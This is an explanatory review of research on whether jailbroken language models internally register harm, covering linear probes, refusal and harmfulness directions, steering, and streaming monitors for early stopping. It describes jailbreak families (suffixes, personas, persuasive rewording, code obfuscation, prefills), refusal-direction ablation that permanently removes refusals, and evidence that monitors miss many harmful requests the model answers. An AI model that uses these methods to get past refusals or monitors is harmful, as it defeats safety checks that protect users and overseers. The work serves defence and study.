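# Do language models recognise harmful content while they generate it? Internal signals, probes and early stopping

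## What does it mean for a model to register harm and keep writing?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for harmful material. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and when one works, the model may write a full harmful answer. The model computes thousands of numbers for every word it writes, and some of them differ between harmful and harmless text. A *harm signal* is any internal quantity that differs in this way. The term does not imply that the model understands the harm or cares about it. Researchers want to know where the signal comes from, why the model keeps writing despite it, and whether a program that reads it could stop the answer partway.

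In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models under a successful attack "occasionally" write clearly harmful content and then append a disclaimer, for instance that the material is illegal. They give no rate. They interpret the disclaimer as a sign that some awareness of harm persisted throughout the answer but was suppressed by the model's tendency to continue fluently, and they built a detector partly on this observation. The disclaimer can also come first, as in one example in *TERM* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks. There, the undefended model opened with a disclaimer and then built the website that the attacker had asked for.

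A simpler explanation is that writing about dangerous procedures often includes warnings, and a model trained on such writing may reproduce them just as it ends a letter with "Yours sincerely". Even so, if the warning tends to follow harmful answers and not harmless ones, something in the model's internal state must differ between the two cases when the warning begins. The warning alone cannot show whether that difference was already there while the model was writing the harmful part, or whether it amounts to anything like a judgement. Answering those questions requires examining the internal state directly.

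### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. This loop never deletes or revises tokens, so a harmful sentence, once generated, remains part of the input for every later token.

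Inside the model each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token, its *hidden state*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, which is typical of the smaller models in this research. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it, in two steps that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

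h_new = h_old + attention + feed-forward

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms the token's updated state. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the newest token's state can reflect the whole text so far. After the last layer, the model converts that state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A 500-token answer from a model of this size involves 16,000 hidden states (500 tokens × 32 layers). The model has to compute these states anyway, so reading them adds little computation.

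A *chat template* marks whose turn it is in a conversation by wrapping the user's message in special tokens. The *assistant header* is the group of template tokens that marks the start of the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that refusals depend on these template tokens. When they left out the ones that follow the user's instruction, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. It therefore matters which token's hidden state is measured. *Prompt-side* measurements use the hidden states of the request and its template, and *response-side* measurements use those of the answer as the model writes it.

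### Refusals, jailbreaks and prefills

Safety training usually teaches a model to imitate example answers and rewards it for answers that people prefer, which tends to produce stock openings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 Chat 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. They also found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

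Some jailbreaks append a string of characters found by an optimisation program. Others rephrase the request persuasively, assign the model a role to play, or hide the request inside code. A *prefill* works on the answer instead of the request. Someone with control of the software places text at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Attackers use prefills to get past the refusal, and researchers also use them to start a model from a chosen point in an answer.

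A jailbreak can succeed without removing refusal from the model's options. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined Vicuna 7B's next-token probabilities during a suffix attack. "Sure" dominated, but words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", still ranked among the top candidates. Their rank matters because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model has an inherent awareness of the attack. A more cautious reading is that the request still raised the odds of a refusal, but the attack raised the odds of compliance by more.

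### Probes and directions

Token probabilities cover only what the model is about to write. To find out what else a hidden state contains, researchers most often use a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and turns it into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. A researcher collects hidden states labelled "harmful" or "harmless" and fits w and b so that p is high for the harmful states and low for the rest. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a probe of this form to predict, before the first token of the answer, whether an input will draw a harmful response. Some papers, such as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), drop the sigmoid and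 flag any token for which w·h + b exceeds zero, which is equivalent to flagging when p exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the researcher had three states from harmful text, (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), and three from harmless text, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −2 separates them. For the harmful state (3, 1), the sum is 2×3 − 2×1 − 2 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. The other two harmful states get the same score, and all three harmless ones get about 0.12.

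The main alternative needs no fitting. A *direction* is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some concept varies, and the usual recipe is the difference of means, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write as

v = normalize(mean of h over harmful examples − mean of h over harmless examples)

where "normalize" scales the result to length one. In the toy example the means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is (2, 0), and v is (1, 0). Scoring a state means taking its dot product with v, which here just returns its first number: 2, 3 and 4 for the harmful states, 0, 1 and 2 for the harmless ones. Two of the states tie at 2, so this direction cannot tell them apart, although the probe could. The probe managed it by subtracting the second number, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in both groups and so carries no information about harm on its own. Fitting found a combination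 that sorts the examples. Whether the model itself relies on that combination is a separate matter.

A direction captures different things depending on the examples and the token used to compute it. The *harmfulness direction* separates harmful from harmless content, while the *refusal direction* separates cases that the model refuses from cases that it answers. Referring to a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct. Besides using directions for scoring, researchers can add one to a model's hidden states while it runs, a technique called *steering*, and see how the output changes.

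### Measures of success and error

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Defense success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the output stays safe. A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Over-refusal* means refusing or stopping a harmless request, such as one for a murder plot for a novel. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

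All of these need a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the late disclaimer can cause errors in the simplest kind, which checks for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if none of 30 such phrases appears anywhere in the answer, and it acknowledges that this judge can be wrong about answers that contain a refusal phrase but still comply. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses a phrase list to detect refusals of harmless queries, and that list includes "illegal" and "is illegal and unethical". If a list like that were applied to harmful requests, it would score a complete harmful answer with a warning at the end as a refusal.

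Judges that are language models do better but still disagree. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common evaluators on 400 answers with human labels and got F1 scores from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a harder set of 330 answers, 73 of which people had judged to be successful jailbreaks, one evaluator reached 85.5% accuracy but an F1 of only 69.6%. Labelling all 330 answers as failed attacks would have given 78% accuracy without detecting a single successful jailbreak, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare. A difference of a few points in attack success rate between two papers may also come from the choice of judge.

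### Three claims to keep apart

Chua and colleagues write of a jailbroken model that "it knows what it is producing". A statement like this can mean three different things. The first is that harmfulness is *decodable*, meaning that a probe or a direction can recover it from the hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model itself *represents* the content as harmful, so that the signal affects what the model does. The third, practical claim is that the signal is *reliable* enough to act on. A decodable signal may have no effect on the model's behaviour, but a developer can still make good use of it if it is reliable.

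Decodability is the easiest to show and the easiest to overstate. Chua and colleagues computed their prompt-side directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. With 4,096 numbers per state and only 600 examples, some weighted sum will almost always split the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Good separation of the training examples is therefore no evidence that the states encode harm. The probe has to work on examples it has not seen, and the harmful and harmless sets should match in topic, length and format, because otherwise the probe may have learned one of those differences instead. For response-side readings, the text already contains the harmful words, so a classifier that reads only the text might do equally well.

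Even high probe accuracy is not enough to establish the claim about representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method, which can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene by changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues ran a test of this sort on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Without steering, the models answered "No". Steering the hidden states along the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to an affirmative one such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". On an ordinary request, both directions push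 the model towards refusing, so their effects can't be told apart. Here they led to opposite answers, so the harmfulness direction must do something other than make the model more likely to refuse. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it assesses a request. The experiment intervened only at the prompt, so a claim about what a model represents halfway through a jailbroken answer would need an intervention during the answer.

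Reliability depends on error rates under the conditions of use. Here the use is *early stopping*, in which a *streaming monitor* scores the response as the model writes it, and the system ends the response once the score crosses a threshold. *AERIC* (2026) proposes such a monitor and requires it to depend only on the text so far, produce a result before the response ends, and use little enough computation to run during ordinary generation. To add protection, a monitor must also flag harmful requests that the model would not have refused.

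In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave 647 indirectly worded harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT, which answered 340 of them at least once in eight tries. A linear probe on the model's hidden states looked strong by the usual summary measure, scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one 91% of the time. But with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the probe flagged 67% of the requests that the model refused and only 21% of those that it answered. The probe read the last token of the request, before the model had written any of its answer. A monitor that reads the response has more text to use and may well do better, but testing this would require measuring its recall at a low false positive rate on the requests that the model actually answers.

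## Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

A jailbroken model often still recognises harm, in the limited sense that its hidden states separate harmful requests or answers from harmless ones. The strength of this signal depends on the attack and on the token at which researchers measure it. Some attacks leave a strong signal before the answer begins. With one attack that rewrites the request, the signal appears only once the model starts writing. When the request is disguised as code, the signal is weak even then.

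### The refusal direction

Research on this question grew out of a finding about refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the mean hidden state for harmful instructions and subtracted the mean for harmless ones, measuring both at the last token of the template, immediately before the answer. As Chua and colleagues summarise the result, removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing, or *ablating*, a direction v of length one means subtracting a hidden state's component along it:

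h_new = h − (v·h)v

The dot product of the new state with v is then zero. Anyone who controls a model's weights can make this edit permanent, which jailbreaks the model but leaves it otherwise useful.

The model refuses almost all of the recipe's harmful instructions and answers almost all of the harmless ones, so the difference between the means could reflect either harm or refusal. Several later papers treated this difference as the model's representation of harm because the recipe contrasts harmful instructions with harmless ones, but the examples cannot support that reading. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful instructions that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

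### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the steering test with the question about killing the lights, collected such cases for Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. The harmful instructions that the models answered came from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. The harmless ones they refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. For instance, Llama 3 refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

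They measured each case at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the template that follows it. Both tokens can draw on the whole request. At every layer they computed the mean state of two ordinary groups, the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and then scored each mismatched case by which mean it resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

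Here cos is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means the case is grouped with the refused harmful instructions.

At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it went on to refuse resembled other harmless ones. At the last template token, the instructions grouped by the model's behaviour instead, so harmful instructions that it was about to answer resembled harmless ones. This pattern held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by behaviour emerged only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens just before the end of the instruction and every template token. The last instruction token was the only one at which both the answered harmful instructions and the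 refused harmless ones grouped by content in all three models.

This changes how to read some older evidence. Several groups had noticed that the model's internal state at the last template token is similar for jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts, and some inferred that a jailbreak misleads the model about what the user wants. If the state at that token mainly reflects what the model is about to do, the similarity is expected, because the model is about to answer both kinds of prompt.

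These results are averages over many instructions. To score individual instructions, Zhao and colleagues averaged s, the difference between two similarities, over all layers. They called the score at the instruction token the model's "belief" of harmfulness and the score at the template token its "belief" of refusal. In Llama 2, harmless instructions that the model refused had negative harmfulness scores, and many, but not all, of the harmful instructions that it answered had positive ones.

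### Does the model use the signal?

Sorting shows only that the information is present, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing it affects refusal. They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction token, and added it to the hidden states of harmless instructions. At the best layer, Llama 3 then refused 94% of them, compared with 100% when they added the refusal direction instead. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. They suspect that models base refusal partly on the harm signal, which is not always sufficient by itself.

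Both directions can cause refusals, but their cosine similarity is low, averaging about 0.1 in Llama 2. By comparison, the hidden states of refused instructions have an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

The causal evidence comes from the *reply inversion task* described earlier, in which only the harmfulness direction tended to flip the model's reply about a harmless instruction from "No" to "Certainly". When the instruction was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to reply "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left its assessment unchanged. The harmfulness direction also makes a model refuse when no question follows the instruction, which it would not do if it simply favoured affirmative words such as "Certainly".

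Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only before the question. They also had to reword the question for Llama 3, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction. These choices do not explain why the two directions produce opposite replies, but they make it hard to compare the strength of the effects.

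The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the direction computed from instructions about hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, whereas the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the model reply "No" to harmful instructions from this category in the inversion task. Subtracting the category's own direction succeeded 100% of the time at the best layer, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for an average over all categories. A single harmfulness direction is therefore a blend of related signals, and a detector built from a narrow set of examples may miss kinds of harm that the model does encode.

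### Jailbreaks before the answer begins

Zhao and colleagues computed harm and refusal scores for three families of successful jailbreak. Optimised suffixes and ready-made templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero. In some cases the harm score stayed high, meaning the model recognised the request as harmful but answered it anyway. Persuasive rewording made the harm score itself negative on some prompts, so by this measure the model represented those requests as harmless.

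Zhao and colleagues also use the harm score as a detector, *Latent Guard*, which flags a request when the score is positive. The score relies on means computed from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of cases each detector classified correctly.

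| Model under attack | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 |
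| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 50.0 |

The suffix, persuasion, template and "harmful, answered" columns contain only harmful requests, so their figures are recall. The false positive rate is 100 minus the figure shown in the last column, where the requests are harmless.

Latent Guard detects persuasion attacks far better than Llama Guard 3, but it still misses 25% to 58% of them, depending on the model. Among harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak, it caught only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2, so its harm score rated a large minority of these requests as harmless. Karne's probe on Gemma also had much lower recall on the requests that the model answered.

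Latent Guard did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught 31.7% and 34.0% of unsafe messages, against 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages, which casts some doubt on its high scores in every column of the table except persuasion. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content. That figure rose to 94.1% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same dataset, including 50 sexual ones, to the harmful mean. This suggests that the hidden states already encoded the harm but the original examples did not represent it. However, the published figures cover only unsafe categories, so the revised detector may simply flag more content of every kind, including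 safe content.

Latent Guard did hold up when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful instructions. They trained each model on between 50 and 400 such instructions paired with compliant answers, after which it accepted harmful instructions that it had not seen in training. The average harm score on those unseen instructions hardly changed, so the signal at the instruction token remained nearly intact. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuning rewarded only compliant answers and did not directly train the model to change how it encoded the request. An attacker who trained the model to erase the signal would be a harder test.

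### Measuring the signal during the answer

All of these measurements stop before the first word of the answer. Chua and colleagues extended them into the answer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To compute a direction for harmful answers, they needed examples of such answers, which safety-trained models normally refuse to write. They obtained these examples by ablating the refusal direction while the models responded to harmful prompts. For comparison, they also collected the models' ordinary refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to harmless ones.

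For each answer they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. Averaging again within each group gave one mean for harmful answers, one for refusals and one for benign answers, from which they computed two directions at every layer:

v_harm = normalize(mean of harmful answers − mean of benign answers)

v_ref = normalize(mean of refusals − mean of harmful answers)

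The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of response to harmful requests, so differences in subject matter should largely cancel out. The harmfulness direction lacks this control because its harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests, while its harmless ones come from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Answers to the two sets differ in topic and wording as well as in harm, and the direction may capture any of these differences.

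The 32-token window adds another uncertainty. In the harmful answer that Chua and colleagues print as an example, the model agrees to help and restates the request before giving the instructions. If other answers start the same way, much of the window covers the model's agreement to help, and the direction may reflect that agreement as much as the dangerous details that follow.

### Where three attacks fall

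Chua and colleagues then measured how far hidden states from three kinds of successful jailbreak lay along each direction. One attack gives the model a persona, another has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, and the third disguises the request as code. They left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, mostly from layer 27 of 32.

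| Input | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer | Refusal signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong | Strong |
| Persona attack | Active | Suppressed | Strong | Strong |
| Rewriting attack | Negative | Active | Strong | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Near benign | Near benign | Weak to moderate | Weak, negative in late layers |
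| Benign request | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The persona attack left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues found for templates. Prompts from the rewriting attack scored lower on the harmfulness direction than even benign prompts, perhaps because, as Chua and colleagues suggest, the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Yet once the model was answering, its hidden states resembled those of answers to openly harmful requests. The harm signal was absent at the end of the request, so it cannot simply have carried over from there, and something about the answer must have brought it out.

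Chua and colleagues' account of Qwen 2.5 7B is less consistent. Answers under the persona and rewriting attacks again grouped with other harmful answers, and answers under code obfuscation again fell between the harmful and benign ones. But the descriptions of the rewriting attack's prompts conflict. A single-layer plot shows moderate to high values on both directions for these prompts, while the discussion of all layers describes a negative harm signal in both models. The evidence that a model can miss the harm in a request but register it in the answer therefore comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B.

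They also report a similar geometry in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. In each model, the harmfulness directions before and during the answer are broadly similar, and so are the two refusal directions. They did not test where the jailbreaks fall along these directions in those models. Zhao and colleagues also studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they call their paper an existence proof. It remains open how jailbroken answers register inside much larger models, including the commercial ones that most people use.

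### What the response-side directions measure

Chua and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between their two response-side directions, v_harm and v_ref, is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. Both directions are defined using the mean of the harmful answers, so a positive value determines the order of the three group means, which helps to show what the directions capture.

Suppose the means are (0, 0) for benign answers, (2, 0) for harmful answers and (3, 3) for refusals. Then v_harm is (1, 0), v_ref is (1, 3) scaled to length one, and the cosine between them is about 0.32, close to Llama's value. The benign, harmful and refusal means score 0, 2 and 3 along v_harm, and 0, 0.6 and 3.8 along v_ref. Whenever the cosine is positive, the benign mean scores lowest along both directions and the refusal mean scores highest.

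In both models, the average refusal scores higher on the harmfulness direction than the average harmful answer, even though a refusal contains no harmful instructions. The direction therefore cannot simply measure how much dangerous material the text contains. It may partly reflect that the request was harmful, which is true whether the model refuses or answers, or it may include some of the model's tendency to refuse. Either would still be a harm signal in the broad sense, but neither would mean that the model is evaluating its own words.

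Chua and colleagues observe that the refusal signal returns during jailbroken answers, and they conclude that it comes too late to change the outcome. But the overlap between v_ref and the harm direction is enough to make harmful answers score higher on v_ref than benign ones, on average. In Qwen, where the similarity is 0.69, the two directions measure nearly the same thing, so the return of the refusal signal adds little to the return of the harm signal.

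The plots may also make the signal look stronger than it usually is. The directions come from averages over 32 tokens, but Chua and colleagues scored each category of answer at the token position where its score peaked. Some adjustment makes sense because different attacks become detectable at different points, but the peak is higher than the typical value. A streaming monitor also could not choose the position this way, because it would not know which attack produced the answer. The clusters show that the signal becomes strong at some point in these answers, but not how long it lasts.

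### Attacks that leave little signal

Code obfuscation is the clearest exception in these measurements. Its prompts looked benign at every layer of Llama, and its answers produced only a moderate harm signal. Chua and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In their main analysis, they report that the answers differ from benign ones and that the model "partially recognizes" the harm, but in their limitations they list the attack among those the model treats as fully benign both before and during the answer.

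The model may still recognise the harm when the reading along this direction is weak. Chua and colleagues built the direction from requests and answers in ordinary prose, and a model might encode harmful code differently, just as it encodes hate and political campaigning differently. They recommend including obfuscated examples when computing the directions. Until someone does so, a developer's monitor that uses the existing direction will detect little, whether or not the model recognises the harm.

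*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence of attacks that evade recognition. The study tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each harmful request into a harmless counterpart, for example turning a question about how to steal personal information into one about how to protect it. This keeps the topic fixed far better than comparing harmful requests with everyday chat. Probes trained on the last token of these prompts reached about 99% accuracy in Llama 2 7B from around the tenth layer onwards.

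He and colleagues applied the probes to jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most attacks as safe. In later layers, the results differed by type of attack. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified attacks that wrapped the request in nested fiction, code or a task such as filling in a table as safe at every layer. They classified attacks that automatically evolved or rewrote a prompt as harmful by the final layers, though these attacks still succeeded.

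He and colleagues interpret a "safe" reading as a sign that the attack has deceived the model about harm, but their probes may well have learned whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which determines the first word of the answer, group by whether the model refuses. When He and colleagues translated the directions from two of their three kinds of probe into words, the harmful side gave "cannot" and "Sorry", and the safe side gave "Sure" and "certain". If the probes did learn refusal, an attack that reads as safe at every layer has suppressed refusal at every layer, and the model could still be encoding the harm elsewhere.

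Their strongest claim, that highly deceptive jailbreaks completely suppress the refusal signal, needs the same caution because it fits some models and attacks much better than others. They traced the signal to a single *attention head*, one of the parallel units that make up the attention step, and scaled its activity so that a plain harmful request scores 1. Under the nested-fiction attack, the score fell to 0.10 in Llama 2 7B and 0.11 in Llama 3 8B, close to complete suppression. In Llama 2 13B and the two Vicuna models, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 under the same attack.

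The suffix and rewriting attacks in the same data, however, left the refusal head at full strength in Llama 2 7B. They also raised a second head, which promotes affirmative openings, almost to the level it reaches on harmless requests. These jailbreaks seem to succeed by strengthening compliance until it outweighs refusal, which stays active. He and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they translated one suffix-attack prompt into words layer by layer. Refusal words such as "Sorry" and affirmative words such as "Sure" both ranked among the top five candidates, but the affirmative words were well ahead in the last few layers.

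He and colleagues also measured both heads and the probe throughout whole answers, but only for individual examples. In an answer to a nested-fiction prompt, the refusal head stayed inactive and the probe gave a safe reading throughout, as it did for a harmless request. In another example, the model began with a refusal, and its internal readings matched those for a plain harmful request. The refusal signal then faded, and the model gave the harmful content. The first example is the closest counterpart to Chua and colleagues' measurements during the response, but it suggests the opposite, because no signal returned once the answer had begun. However, these readings probably reflect refusal, so they do not show whether a harm signal was also present.

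A probe can therefore detect something other than what its name suggests. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on 3,600 examples from a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and tested it on 400 more. Accuracy rose from 76% in the early layers to 93% in the later ones, which they interpret as harmful meaning becoming easier to separate with depth. They do not explicitly state what the labels were, but their plots divide the attacks into successful and failed ones, and the successful attacks drift towards the "harmful" side from the middle layers onwards. A probe trained to predict whether an attack will succeed would produce the same pattern. By contrast, the probes that He and colleagues trained classified the most deceptive attacks as "safe".

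## What does the model reveal when it is interrupted partway through an answer?

Researchers can look for a harm signal in a model's hidden states, or they can stop the model partway through an answer, add a few words and see how it responds. Many jailbroken models then refuse, or give a fairly high probability to a statement that the content is illegal, although they would have continued the harmful answer if left alone. However, the added words give the model something new to process, so these tests show what it can work out about the text so far, which may differ from what it had recognised while writing.

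### Asking a model to judge an answer

The idea grew out of a simpler test of complete answers. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pasted each answer into a new prompt and asked a language model whether the text was harmful. This model could be a second copy of the one that wrote the answer. It saw only the answer, so the jailbreak prompt could not act on it directly.

One study collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and asked each model whether its own answers were harmful. When the question came after the answer, GPT-3.5 flagged 98% of its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones, while Llama 2 flagged 98% and 9%. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless answers, including a reply about how to open a spreadsheet.

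The paper's subtitle claims that models "know they are being tricked", but GPT-3.5 judged Llama 2's answers slightly more accurately than its own (100% against 99%). The test therefore shows that a model can classify finished text, whether or not it wrote that text. The answers were also fairly easy to judge, since Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful ones from Llama 2 and could not get the optimised-suffix attack to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports a broader test, in which models identified attacked inputs and outputs with high accuracy, even when adversarial suffixes defeated Llama Guard and moderation services. It also acknowledges that attackers can target the judging step.

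### The gap between judging and answering

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared how models judge a jailbreak with how they respond to it. They used 500 prompts from an attack that rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside an innocent-looking task, such as filling in a table. Each model received every prompt twice, once directly and once inside a question asking whether the request was harmful. The table shows percentages of the 500 prompts.

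| Model | Judged harmful | Answered safely | Judged harmful but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 53 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 35 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 | 8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 21 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 37 | 62.6 |

The larger Llama model judged the requests better than the smaller one but answered them safely less often. A model can also judge a harmful request harmless and still answer it safely, as Llama 3.1 8B did for 12.6% of the prompts.

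This comparison has no harmless prompts, so a model that labelled every request harmful would score 100% in the first column. Over-flagging does seem to be a problem. Ding and colleagues also tested self-examination, the method from *LLM Self Defense*, on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 69% to 50% in Gemma 2 and from 90% to 74% in GPT-4o, and they suspect that the judge was misclassifying harmless material. Their prompt puts the question about harm before the text, the order that produced more false alarms in Llama 2.

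They also looked for the gap inside the models, using the final-layer hidden state of each prompt's last token. Jailbreak prompts lay closer to harmless requests than plain harmful prompts did, and adding an instruction to judge moved them back towards the harmful side. This may be weak evidence about harm, because the instruction also changes what the model is about to do. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harm from refusal and found that the state at the end of the prompt largely reflects that upcoming action.

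Ding and colleagues propose a defence that uses a single prompt to tell the model to check the request for harm, then refuse if it finds any and help if it doesn't. Across seven attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 5% in Gemma 2 and from 57% to 1% in Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the instruction about how to respond, Gemma 2's attack success rate on two of the attacks rose from 0% to 87%. They take this as evidence that a model does not act on its judgement unless told to. But they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On one of the two attacks, GPT-4o rated the same answers 1.16 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), so most of them were apparently safe replies that lacked the expected wording. On the other attack the average was 2.94, which gives their conclusion better support.

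### How SafeProbing works

*SafeProbing*, the detector that Zhao, Wang and colleagues based partly on late disclaimers, interferes less than asking the model for a verdict, which gives it a new task. The detector appends "Note that this is" to the answer so far and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. This probability should be higher after a harmful answer than after a soup recipe. The user never sees the added words, and the answer continues without them.

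The score is the average *loss* on the target phrase:

L = −(1/k) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₖ)]

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical", and each p is the probability the model gives that token based on all the preceding text, including the earlier words of the phrase. The logarithms are natural, so e⁻ᴸ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A loss of 0.58 corresponds to a mean probability of about 0.56, and the detector's threshold of 2.0 to about 0.14. In a harmless answer to a maths problem, the losses ranged from about 8.5 to 10, or mean probabilities of about 0.0002 or less.

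An average can hide a very unlikely first word. Suppose the phrase has three tokens and the model finds the last two easy to predict once it has seen "illegal", giving each a probability of 0.9. Those two contribute only about 0.1 each to the sum. The loss then reaches 2.0 when the probability of "illegal" is just 0.003:

(5.79 + 0.105 + 0.105) / 3 = 2.0

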